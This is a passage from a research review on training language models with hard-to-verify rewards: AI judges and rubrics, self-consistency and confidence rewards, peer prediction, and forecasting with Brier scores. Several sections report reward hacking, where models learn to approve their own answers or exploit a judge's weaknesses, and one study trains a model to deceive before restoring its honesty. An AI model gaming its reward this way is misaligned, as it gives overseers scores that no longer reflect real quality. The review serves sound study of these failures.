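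When the same judges gave one overall verdict instead, training reached 80.8% with the smaller judge and 85.6% with the larger one. So the checklist helped the weaker judge and made little difference to the stronger one. The smaller judge had approved only 48% of fully correct answers when it gave one verdict, but recognised 87% of the criteria that answers met when it took them one by one. (Part of that difference arises because an overall verdict also covers content that the program ignores.)

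Since the true requirements were known, Dash and colleagues could also measure how much the checklist's source affected accuracy. In shorter runs with the smaller judge, accuracy reached 75.1% with the untrained model's own checklists, 82.4% with DeepSeek-R1's, and 85.9% with the true requirements. Switching to the larger judge while keeping DeepSeek-R1's checklists added only 1.6 points, so once the judge was reasonably good, better criteria improved accuracy more than a better judge did.

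### How models game an AI judge

The most extreme failure occurs when a model judges itself and training updates the judge along with the writer. The model can then get more reward by approving more of its own answers, which Dash and colleagues call "always-yes collapse". In their experiment, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while the measured reward rose. They stabilised training by penalising suspicious approvals and continuing to train the judge on examples with known labels. With these measures, accuracy reached 77.0%, a modest gain that still depended on correct labels from outside the model.

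A model can learn a judge's weaknesses even when the judge is frozen and can't become more lenient. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to write stories for a judge with a fixed rubric. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but when GPT-5.2 compared the stories with the untrained model's, their win rate levelled off early at around 55–65%. The trained model also repeated phrases more often, and some of its stories contained stray non-English fragments mid-sentence.

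Written criteria don't remove a judge's other biases either. A survey of rubric research, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), reports that Pombal and colleagues found that AI judges favour answers from their own model family even when the criteria are fully objective. The judges passed wrong answers at rates of up to 50%.

A program can limit some of this damage. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) studied maths problems with known answers in formats that programs struggle to match. At its most lenient setting, a reward model built for maths accepted 46% of the wrong answers. At the strictest setting they tried, it accepted 18%, but it also rejected more than a third of the correct ones. So they had a program sort answers into right and wrong, and used the reward model only to rank answers within each group. This method only works when a program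 can do the sorting.

Other remedies in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* change the rubric. A system named DR Tulu adds negative criteria during training to penalize tricks that have started to appear, but this works only after someone or something has noticed the trick. Another system, CHERRL, avoids that problem by planting known biases in AI judges so that researchers can see when a model begins to exploit them, but nobody has a list of the biases that judges already have.

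### Changing the criteria before the model exploits them

Motwani and colleagues tried to counter such tricks by regularly changing what they rewarded. For each prompt, the model in training writes eight stories. A frozen copy of the model from before training compares the stories in pairs, on one criterion at a time. A story's reward on each criterion is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.

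Training begins with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt. It adds a new criterion every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest has half the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.

The fourth criterion, narrative tension, enters at step 300. It gets a weight of 1/2, and the three older criteria (following the prompt, plot and character) get 1/2 ÷ 3 = 1/6 each. Suppose a story wins five of its seven comparisons on tension, and six, four and three on the others. Its reward is

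1/2 × 5/7 + 1/6 × (6/7 + 4/7 + 3/7) = 2/3

When the fifth criterion enters at step 400, the weight of narrative tension drops from 1/2 to 1/8.

The researchers chose the interval of 100 steps based on runs that trained on one criterion alone. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined. The curriculum therefore moves on at about the point where, on average, training on a single criterion stops improving the stories.

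#### Why compare instead of score

Absolute scores can rise for every story until nearly all of them are close to the maximum, which leaves few differences for the model to learn from. Win rates within a group always average 1/2, so they can't all rise together. A judge that compares stories also doesn't need a consistent scale, because it only has to order them correctly. Since every story comes from the same model, a judge's preference for its own model family should largely cancel out.

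Judging one criterion at a time makes each comparison more informative. Motwani and colleagues calculate that when stories are closely matched, an overall verdict that weighs 13 criteria equally carries only about 1/169 as much information about any one of them as a comparison on that criterion alone. But judging each criterion separately requires many comparisons. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so 13 criteria require 364 comparisons for every prompt.

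Comparing the stories can't reveal a fault that all eight share, and it doesn't protect against a judge that consistently prefers the worse story.

#### Whether the model can recognise its better stories

The method assumes a generation–verification gap in story-writing, meaning that a model can judge stories better than it can write them. To test this, the researchers had the untrained model write N stories for a prompt, compare every pair and choose the overall winner. GPT-5.2, whose verdicts they treated as the truth, then compared these winners with single attempts. The winners beat single attempts more often than chance from N = 2 onwards, and their advantage grew with N. The advantage was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one at every N.

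For a choice between two stories, the gap is a simple product:

gap = average difference in quality × (chance that the judge picks the better story − 1/2)

Pairs that differ more in quality count more toward this chance. If quality runs from 0 to 1, two stories differ by 0.1 on average, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gap is 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.02. If the judge is right only 40% of the time, the gap is −0.01.

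Motwani and colleagues prove that a small, idealised training step changes average quality in proportion to this gap. The proof uses the covariance between reward and quality, as in the rule from evolutionary biology for how traits spread. So training stops improving the stories when they become equally good or the judge can no longer tell them apart, and it makes them worse once the model has found errors that make the judge prefer worse stories.

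#### Results in fiction and health

On the main fiction benchmark, GPT-5.2 preferred stories from the model trained with the new method to the untrained model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for training with a fixed rubric and absolute scores. The new method was still improving results after 1,000 steps, while the fixed rubric had stalled within a few hundred. The new method also worked better on larger models. Win rates against each model's own untrained version rose from 54.6% with 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% with 14 billion.

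People agreed that the stories had improved. Three professionals with creative writing experience each compared 500 pairs without knowing which model wrote which story, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on about 71% of the comparisons. They saw only stories from the trained and untrained models, so their verdicts don't show how much the changing criteria contributed.

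GPT-5.2's verdicts suggest that most of the improvement in fiction came from the comparisons. Training with comparisons and a fixed rubric reached 69.6%, while training with absolute scores and changing criteria reached only 55.7%. The order of the criteria hardly seemed to matter. Motwani and colleagues had planned a progression from basic craft to style, but three random orders did as well or better, reaching 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. So the sequence is a curriculum only in a loose sense, and its benefit probably comes from changing the criteria.

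Comparing outputs and scoring them individually can give different answers about whether a model has improved. On a second fiction benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the trained model's stories in 59% of pairs, but when it scored stories one at a time, the model's average was slightly lower after training (40.0) than before (40.8).

For health questions, the researchers used 13 general criteria, such as factual correctness and appropriate uncertainty, and added one every 50 steps.

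| Training method | Gain on all of HealthBench | Gain on the part with criteria that several physicians validated |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed general rubric, absolute scores | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| A separate rubric for each question | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| Changing criteria, absolute scores | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Changing criteria, comparisons | 14.6% | 25.4% |

Here the changing criteria produced most of the gain, and comparisons added little. Motwani and colleagues suggest that this is because health criteria are easier to check. Whether a response lists a treatment's side effects is closer to a matter of fact than whether a plot is clear, so absolute scores are already fairly reliable. The gains may be somewhat overstated, since the researchers drew the 13 criteria partly from HealthBench's rubrics, which are also used to score the test.

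### Going back to the expert

Motwani and colleagues fix all their criteria before training starts. Ye and Benton instead update their judge during training, when it has stopped being useful. The judge starts as the same weak model they are training. Every 50 steps, the expert grades about 100 new outputs. If the expert's scores have clearly fallen, they pause training, collect the expert's written comments on fresh outputs, use them to update the judge, and resume. They check often because over-optimisation proved difficult to reverse.

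Another test applied the method to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as intended. Claude Haiku 4.5 read real research proposals and, for each one, wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. As with the short stories, a stronger Claude model played the expert.

| | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
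| Stand-in for the expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Rise in expert score when training directly on it | 39 points | 18 points |
| Share recovered by the weak judge alone | 8% | 39% |
| Share recovered by updating the judge's prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Share recovered by fine-tuning the judge | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

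The shares are fractions of the performance gap recovered. The savings are relative to having the expert grade every output in training, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings.

Updating the prompt means giving the weak judge a rubric based on the expert's comments, or a few examples of the expert's grading. For stories, this recovered about 14 of the 39 points, compared with 3 for the weak judge with its original prompt. For experiment plans, it recovered slightly less than the original prompt did. Later updates added little in either setting. By then the model had learned to write things that the judge overrated, and a new prompt could not fully correct the judge's scores.

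Fine-tuning the judge, which changes its parameters, worked much better. Ye and Benton trained the judge to reproduce the expert's written assessments. They repeated this at fixed intervals of a few hundred steps, because fine-tuned judges stayed reliable enough that the timing hardly mattered.

The expert's written comments were essential. When the researchers trained a story judge on the expert's scores alone, over-optimisation began within 200 steps of every update. A judge trained on the comments without the scores did as well as one trained on both. If the same holds for human experts, they could skip the awkward step of choosing a score and just say what is wrong with a piece of work.

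These figures warrant caution. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. In the second setting, the expert, the judge and the model in training were all Claude models, which may share preferences that a human expert would not. Nobody carried out the planned experiments, so a "better" plan is one that Claude Opus 4.5 rated more highly.

### When nobody knows what good work looks like

Each of these methods depends on a source of judgement the researchers trust. Gunjal and colleagues had reference answers, Motwani and colleagues wrote their criteria by hand, and Ye and Benton had an expert whose judgements were correct by definition.

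Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, show how much of the useful information can come from such a source. They extracted the important keywords from good reference answers to open-ended prompts. During training, a program checked whether new answers contained those keywords in a similar order and had a similar length and format. On five tests of open-ended instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 31.1, compared with 28.3 for one trained with an AI judge and rubrics. Matching keywords is a crude way to mark an answer, and it probably worked because the references already contained most of what a judge would need to know.

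These methods extend reliable judgement to many more outputs, which would be valuable in medicine, where good judges exist but have little time. They can't supply that judgement where it doesn't exist, as with the pension forecast.

An economist could still write a rubric for the forecast. It might require a comparison with similar reforms, a stated probability and a discussion of how workers will respond. An AI judge might check these features of a well-argued forecast without error, but a model could learn to satisfy all of them and still be wrong about what the reform will do.

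A mistaken criterion is worse than a missing one, because training pushes the model towards the mistake. For example, a rubric written by a physicist in 1880 would probably have required an explanation of light to mention the aether, and a better judge would only have enforced that error more consistently.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* also cites a proof by Gupta and colleagues that any finite, fixed list of criteria fails to capture some possible true reward. The proof doesn't show that a particular rubric misses what matters for a particular task.

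The best reply to these objections is that a rubric's author doesn't need to know the answer to each question. Scientists insist on control groups and blinding without knowing how an experiment will turn out, because they learned from earlier mistakes that these precautions lead to fewer wrong conclusions. A rubric can pass on that kind of knowledge.

Some evidence supports the reply. In a comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained on an AI judge's plain scores got 23.9% on HealthBench, and one trained with rubrics based on reference answers got 35.9%. Rubrics written without the reference answers gave 32.0%, about two-thirds of that improvement. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%. The general health criteria in Motwani and colleagues' experiment also contained no answers to particular questions, and they did better than rubrics written for each question.

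But those rubrics were based on knowledge of what good medical advice looks like. The model that wrote criteria without references had learned a great deal of medicine from its training data, and Motwani and colleagues drew on physicians. Doctors have also had a long time to find out which habits help patients. On a task where nobody has ever learned which answers were right, a criterion may sound sensible but be useless. The survey describes a case in which Chen and colleagues compared rubric scores with conversion rates. Criteria about users' trust predicted those rates and criteria about technical capability did not, though both kinds would have looked reasonable without the outcome data.

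Training may also break the link between a criterion and the quality it stands for. A person who attaches a probability to a forecast has often thought about the uncertainty, but a model can learn to attach one because it earns reward. Researchers could test a forecasting rubric on old forecasts whose outcomes are known, to see whether its criteria identify people who forecast well. They would still need to test whether the criteria identify good forecasts from a model trained to satisfy them.

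## Can a model's agreement with itself supply the reward?

A good rubric needs an author who knows what good work looks like. Some researchers have tried to do without such an author by deriving the reward from the model being trained. A language model is trained on so much text that it may be able to produce a correct answer but not do so reliably. If its correct answers agree with one another more than its wrong ones do, the reward could be based on that agreement instead of a judge's assessment.

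### The majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of a test without showing them the answers, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers each question many times, and the most common final answer serves as the label:

reward = 1 if an answer matches the most common answer, otherwise 0

They drew 64 answers per question for the vote and used 32 of them for training.

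Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question 15 times independently, and each answer receives a reward of 1 if it matches the majority and 0 if it doesn't. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 79% of the time. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 0.85 and wrong ones 0.31, so training favours the correct answer. If each answer has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 21% of the time and the two averages swap, so training favours the wrong answer.

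The 60% has to hold for the particular question. A model that always gets six questions in ten right and the other four wrong also scores 60%, but its votes are unanimous, so it learns nothing from them. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between chance error in a small sample and bias in the model's true majority. Taking more samples reduces the chance error, but the bias generally can't be identified without outside labels.

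He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where repeated training leads. If the model gives the majority answer with probability p, the best response to one round of rewards is to give it with probability

p_new = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the penalty on drifting from the model's previous version. In other words, the odds of the majority answer grow by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2, a 60% answer rises to 75% and then to 86%. Real training steps go only part of the way. But as long as the majority answer stays the same, He and colleagues prove, the model ends up giving it every time, right or wrong. They call this sharpening.

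The method worked well on maths tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Llama-3.1-8B, a general model from another developer, improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. The maths model's score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

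After training, one smaller model's single answers scored more than 20 points higher than its original majority vote. Teaching the model to give its original majority answer more consistently on each question could at most have matched that vote, so what it learned on some questions must have helped it on others.

#### Wrong labels that give right rewards

On the mathematics exam, the majority label was right only 37% of the time at first, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers were so scattered that, even when the majority label was wrong, most of them didn't match it and correctly received no reward.

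That 92% is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose that, of ten answers to a question, two give the same wrong number, one is right, and the other seven are wrong in different ways. Seven of the ten rewards are correct, but training reinforces only the two matching wrong answers. Many hard-to-supervise questions, such as whether a piece of code is safe to run, have a yes-or-no answer, and on these a wrong label makes every reward wrong.

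### The model's confidence

Majority votes need short answers that a program can compare. Confidence can be measured on any text. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, call their method Intuitor. As it writes, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. Their reward, self-certainty, measures how far these probabilities are from uniform:

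self-certainty = −(1 / nV) × Σ_i Σ_j log(V × p_ij)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, V is the size of the vocabulary, and p_ij is the probability of token j at step i. The formula doesn't take into account whether the answer is true. With a vocabulary of two tokens, self-certainty is 0 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.51 for 0.9 and 0.1, and 1.61 for 0.99 and 0.01.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems with GRPO and changed only the source of the reward.

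| Reward in training | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH-500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding confidence worked nearly as well as using the answer key on maths and better on code, which none of these runs trained on. Results from the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B may help explain why. It solved 0.2% of the school maths problems before training and 71.1% afterwards. The model couldn't have learned arithmetic from its own confidence, but it produced repetitive text at first, and training probably taught it to write coherently enough to use the arithmetic it already knew.

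### Labels that fit together

Jiaxin Wen, who led the study of how RLHF can mislead people, later worked on a way to avoid human labels altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It labels a whole set of claims as true or false and looks for the labels that best fit together:

score = α × Σ_i log P(label i | claim i, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

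The first term, weighted by the constant α, is mutual predictability, which is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. The second term counts simple contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked true. Without this term, the search can end up giving every claim the same label.

There are far too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

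1. Give random labels to about eight claims.
2. Pick a claim and give it the label the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. Repair any contradictions this creates.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

The model then trains on the finished labels.

| Task | ICM labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
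| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% with true labels |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% with true labels |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% with labels from crowd workers |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% with true labels |

The blog task comes closest to a hard-to-supervise one, because five human annotators averaged only 60% accuracy on it, ten points better than guessing. The model had the relevant knowledge, but human labels would not have revealed it.

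Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant's average score matched that of one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, though it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. The grader was another of Anthropic's reward models, so the result shows that ICM can replace human labels on ordinary requests, but not that the assistant was right where people would be wrong.

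### How much of the gain comes from the reward

In several experiments, uninformative rewards or labels did well. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes a study that gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. This is surprising because random rewards should, on average, teach a model nothing.

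The cause of these gains is still unsettled. The training algorithm's cap on each update may strengthen habits the model already has. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that training activates memorised answers. Two results support this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. The gains also largely vanished on the 2025 examination. The effect depends heavily on the model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of OLMo-2 got different results after training on identical answers with identical random rewards.

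These findings cast doubt on part of Zuo and colleagues' results, since their largest gains came from the same Qwen model. Their Llama result is better evidence that the vote itself helps, because random rewards did little for Llama models or made them worse.

He and colleagues trained a model on its own majority answers to 32 problems, which they picked because those answers were almost always wrong. The model still improved on two other maths tests, so a higher test score after label-free training is poor evidence that the model's own labels were right.

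ICM has a similar problem. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that just putting a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt closed 53–93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Using the model's own predictions as examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83–100%. On the blog task, they found that the untrained model already scored about 75%, roughly ten points higher than Wen and colleagues had reported, so there was little left to elicit.

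They also found a leak in the test of misconceptions, where the consistency rule used the true labels. If a question had several wrong answers, the rule forced them all to share a label, so identifying one obvious falsehood revealed the labels of the rest. When they ran ICM itself on the helpfulness task, its label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

Increasing the training examples from 2,000 to about 30,000 added roughly another ten points when the model trained on true labels. Most of the label-free methods tested either gained nothing from the extra data or collapsed towards chance. One would expect this if these methods bring out what a model already knows, while true labels can also teach it something new.

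### Collapse after prolonged training

He et al. compared five rewards based on votes or confidence, training Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, training with the majority vote as the reward matched or beat training with true answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. With the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Each reward failed differently. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token made the model repeat itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly when the reward was based on votes or self-certainty.

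When the model was trained separately on each of 25 problems, its answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, it became more confident in its original answer.

Training runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse to a direction of change that many problems share, so that making the model more confident in its answer to one problem also shifts its answers to the others. Removing this shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it made the runs collapse again.

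The obvious remedy is to stop training early, but developers can't tell from the reward when to stop. Shrivastava and colleagues note that choosing when to stop requires questions with known answers. On a task that nobody can mark, developers would see only the rising reward.

Other remedies make the vote stricter. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and it also labels some answers as wrong. This helps when the model is unsure but not when it is confidently mistaken. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to check answers, so a common wrong answer can lose the vote, but this helps only where such a tool exists.

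### A falsehood can be just as coherent

ICM's score rewards labels that follow any single concept the model has learned well, whether or not that concept is truth. Wen and colleagues showed this with a task designed to be impossible, in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing because the model had not learned to connect a poem's quality with the sun.

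It is more worrying when a wrong idea comes to the model more readily than the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with several label-free methods, including a relative of ICM that needs less compute. When each maths question included a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. When the task was to judge which political claims were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the claims by political leaning instead.

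The methods' confidence also did little to show whether a question had a correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with statements of political values, which have no correct label. The methods were about as confident on the values as on the maths, which would have misled a developer who used confidence to find the questions a model can answer.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives the best defence of coherence. A few trusted labels fit countless rules, so we need a way to choose among them. The paper argues that the rule most natural to a pretrained model is the best available choice, because the model summarises more data than any other source we have. On this view, coherence extends outside knowledge to new cases but doesn't replace it. That is a sound reason to use coherence alongside reliable labels, but it offers little help where there are no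 such labels.

### Agreement between different models

If one model's mistakes are consistent, a second model might expose them. Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree 58% of the time, and when they agree they are right 84% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree but are still right only 70% of the time. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists correlated errors among the risks that grow as rewards depend less on independent evidence.

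Peer prediction, a method from economics for getting honest reports when nobody can check them, uses agreement more cleverly than a vote. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, the predictor, estimates how likely each answer is. The score of model s is

S_s = Σ_t [log P(answer t | answer s) − log P(answer t)]

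where t runs over the participants' answers. A model earns a high score if reading its answer helps the predictor guess what the others wrote. If the probability of another model's answer rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the gain is 0.69. If it falls to 0.1, the loss is 0.69.

The incentive argument assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers relate. When all participants are honest, a model's expected score is the information its answer carries about the others' answers. Distorting an answer can't add information, so no model gains by lying while the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty also yields scores at least as high as any other stable arrangement, and that it remains nearly optimal when starting beliefs differ, provided there are enough varied participants and predictors.

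"Honest" here means reporting what one believes. If every model has the same misconception, their honest answers all contain it, so they predict one another well and score highly. The method still has one advantage over a vote. A model that understands a problem can sometimes explain the mistake the others will make, and its answer then helps to predict theirs even though it disagrees with them.

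In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive and then trained it on peer-prediction scores. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Rewards from a 7-billion-parameter AI judge worked less well. A weak predictor can work well because it has to rely on the answers it reads, so misleading answers harm its guesses more than a stronger predictor's.

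The same training hardly changed an ordinary Llama model. The training had restored honesty to a model that could already answer correctly, which is different from adding knowledge.

The method worked less well when many participants lied. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, lying scored better than honesty once two of the four lied. A much smaller predictor was more resistant to lying. Results also varied by subject. Across topics, average scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). Many hard-to-supervise questions are more like those in the humanities than those in mathematics.

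### Which answers a model might already hold

A model has plausibly learned an answer if its training data could have taught it, even if people can't recognise that answer. Models trained on blog posts by authors of known gender learned a pattern that most readers miss. Similarly, a model trained on a lot of code and many reports of security flaws may be able to tell whether a long program is dangerous when its reviewer can't. It may also be able to tell whether a reply follows a written principle, or whether step 40 of an argument contradicts step 3. In these cases the problem is to get the model to use what it has learned, and rewarding its agreement with itself can help.

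Even then it may fail. Canavan and colleagues tested methods for telling malicious computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as they would be in practice, every label-free method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one at most 75% of the time.

The pension forecast is different because no text in the model's training data reports what this reform did. That data may contain more about past reforms than any one economist knows, and combining it could improve the forecast. But where economists share a mistaken assumption, rewarding agreement will favour that assumption. The same problem probably applies to judging whether an experiment shows that a model is honest, since researchers have few settled cases from which a model could have learned what good evidence looks like.

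## Can later events or finished research supply the reward?

Anyone with the right statistics can grade a ten-year forecast of a pension reform's effects once the ten years have passed, though nobody can grade it when it is made. Developers can reward forecasts after the events have happened, score a model on whether it reaches the results of research it has never seen, or reward research ideas by how they later fared. Outcomes provide information from outside the model, which the model's agreement with itself does not, so they can contradict both the model and its judges.

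### Why a good score rewards honest probabilities

A forecast usually takes the form of a probability, so one outcome can't prove it right or wrong. The Brier score measures how far off it was:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so training uses the negative of the score as the reward. The table shows the scores for three forecasts when the true chance is 80%.

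| Forecast | Cost if the event happens | Cost if it doesn't | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

If the forecaster believes the chance is q, the expected cost of reporting p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term by reporting a different number, and the first term is zero only when p equals q, so the honest report has the lowest average penalty. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Many reasonable-looking scores lack it. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, and q were 0.8, the average penalty would be 0.32 for reporting 0.8 and 0.20 for reporting 1.0, so a model would learn to exaggerate.

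### Training on events that have resolved

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the negative Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a position paper, reports that early work of this kind improved Brier scores by 5–10%. It also warns that long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. One likely reason is that each training event has only one outcome, and a model that sees the same event often enough can learn that outcome instead of the probability.

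More data would help, but waiting for new events is slow. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have a limited supply of questions, and most are yes-or-no questions that a model can get right half the time with bad reasoning. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, made questions from old news instead. The model being trained still has to predict these events if they happened after its training data ends. A language model wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 articles, and 52,183 remained after strict filtering.

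They used these questions, plus 2,000 from a forecasting site, to train Qwen3-8B. For most of them, the model had to name an answer and give the probability q that it was correct. A version of the Brier score gave a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. With this reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because guessing on hard questions added little reward. An honest guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, and "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0. They then added a bonus of 1 for a correct answer, which raises the average for the same guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The bonus doesn't depend on q, so the honest probability is still the best one to report.

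On 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 15 times as many parameters. Its stated confidence also became more reliable on ordinary tests of science and factual knowledge.

The researchers in that work chose the articles for the model. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search a dated news archive for itself. The model forecast each event at several dates before it resolved, which turned 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket into 3,965 forecasting tasks. On later events, from March to May 2026, the trained model's top choice was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6% before training, and its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (These scores add up the errors over all possible outcomes, so they run higher than those in the table.) Spreading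 the probability evenly over the outcomes, which requires no knowledge, would have scored 0.771, only slightly worse than the model before training.

Ye and colleagues also found that standard GRPO distorts a proper score because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If an event has a true chance of 80% and a group of forecasts all lie close to 0.8, their scores are about four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen as when it does. The division removes that difference, so the cases in which the event happens get four times too much weight. Training then pushes the forecasts towards 94%, as if the odds were 80 to 5 instead of 80 to 20. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecasts. In experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the top choice was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy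 would have missed the problem. Both teams left the division out.

### How good AI forecasters have become

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares AI systems with its best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935), though four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, although its human forecasts date from 2024.

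These results show how well AI systems forecast, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from outcome rewards. They do show that outcomes help in choosing which forecasters to trust. A team of all 274 bots in the Metaculus comparison trailed the professionals by about 12 points, and nobody could have identified the ten best bots without resolved questions.

### What later events can't mark

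The pension forecast can't be checked in time to reward a model in training now, and even later nobody will know what would have happened without the reform. Developers could reward forecasts about the reform's first year instead, but its main effects may come later. Chandak and colleagues also left out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. Developers can use outcomes to grade the number at the end of an analysis, but not the analysis itself.

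A second difficulty is getting enough cases. For events with a true chance of 80%, a model that forecasts 0.8 beats one that forecasts 0.7 by only 0.01 per event on average. On any single event, it gains 0.05 if the event happens and loses 0.15 if it doesn't. The average advantage reaches twice its standard error only after about 250 independent events. Elections, share prices and sports results supply that many quickly, but major pension reforms don't. Forecasting the same event on several dates gives the model more practice without adding independent outcomes.

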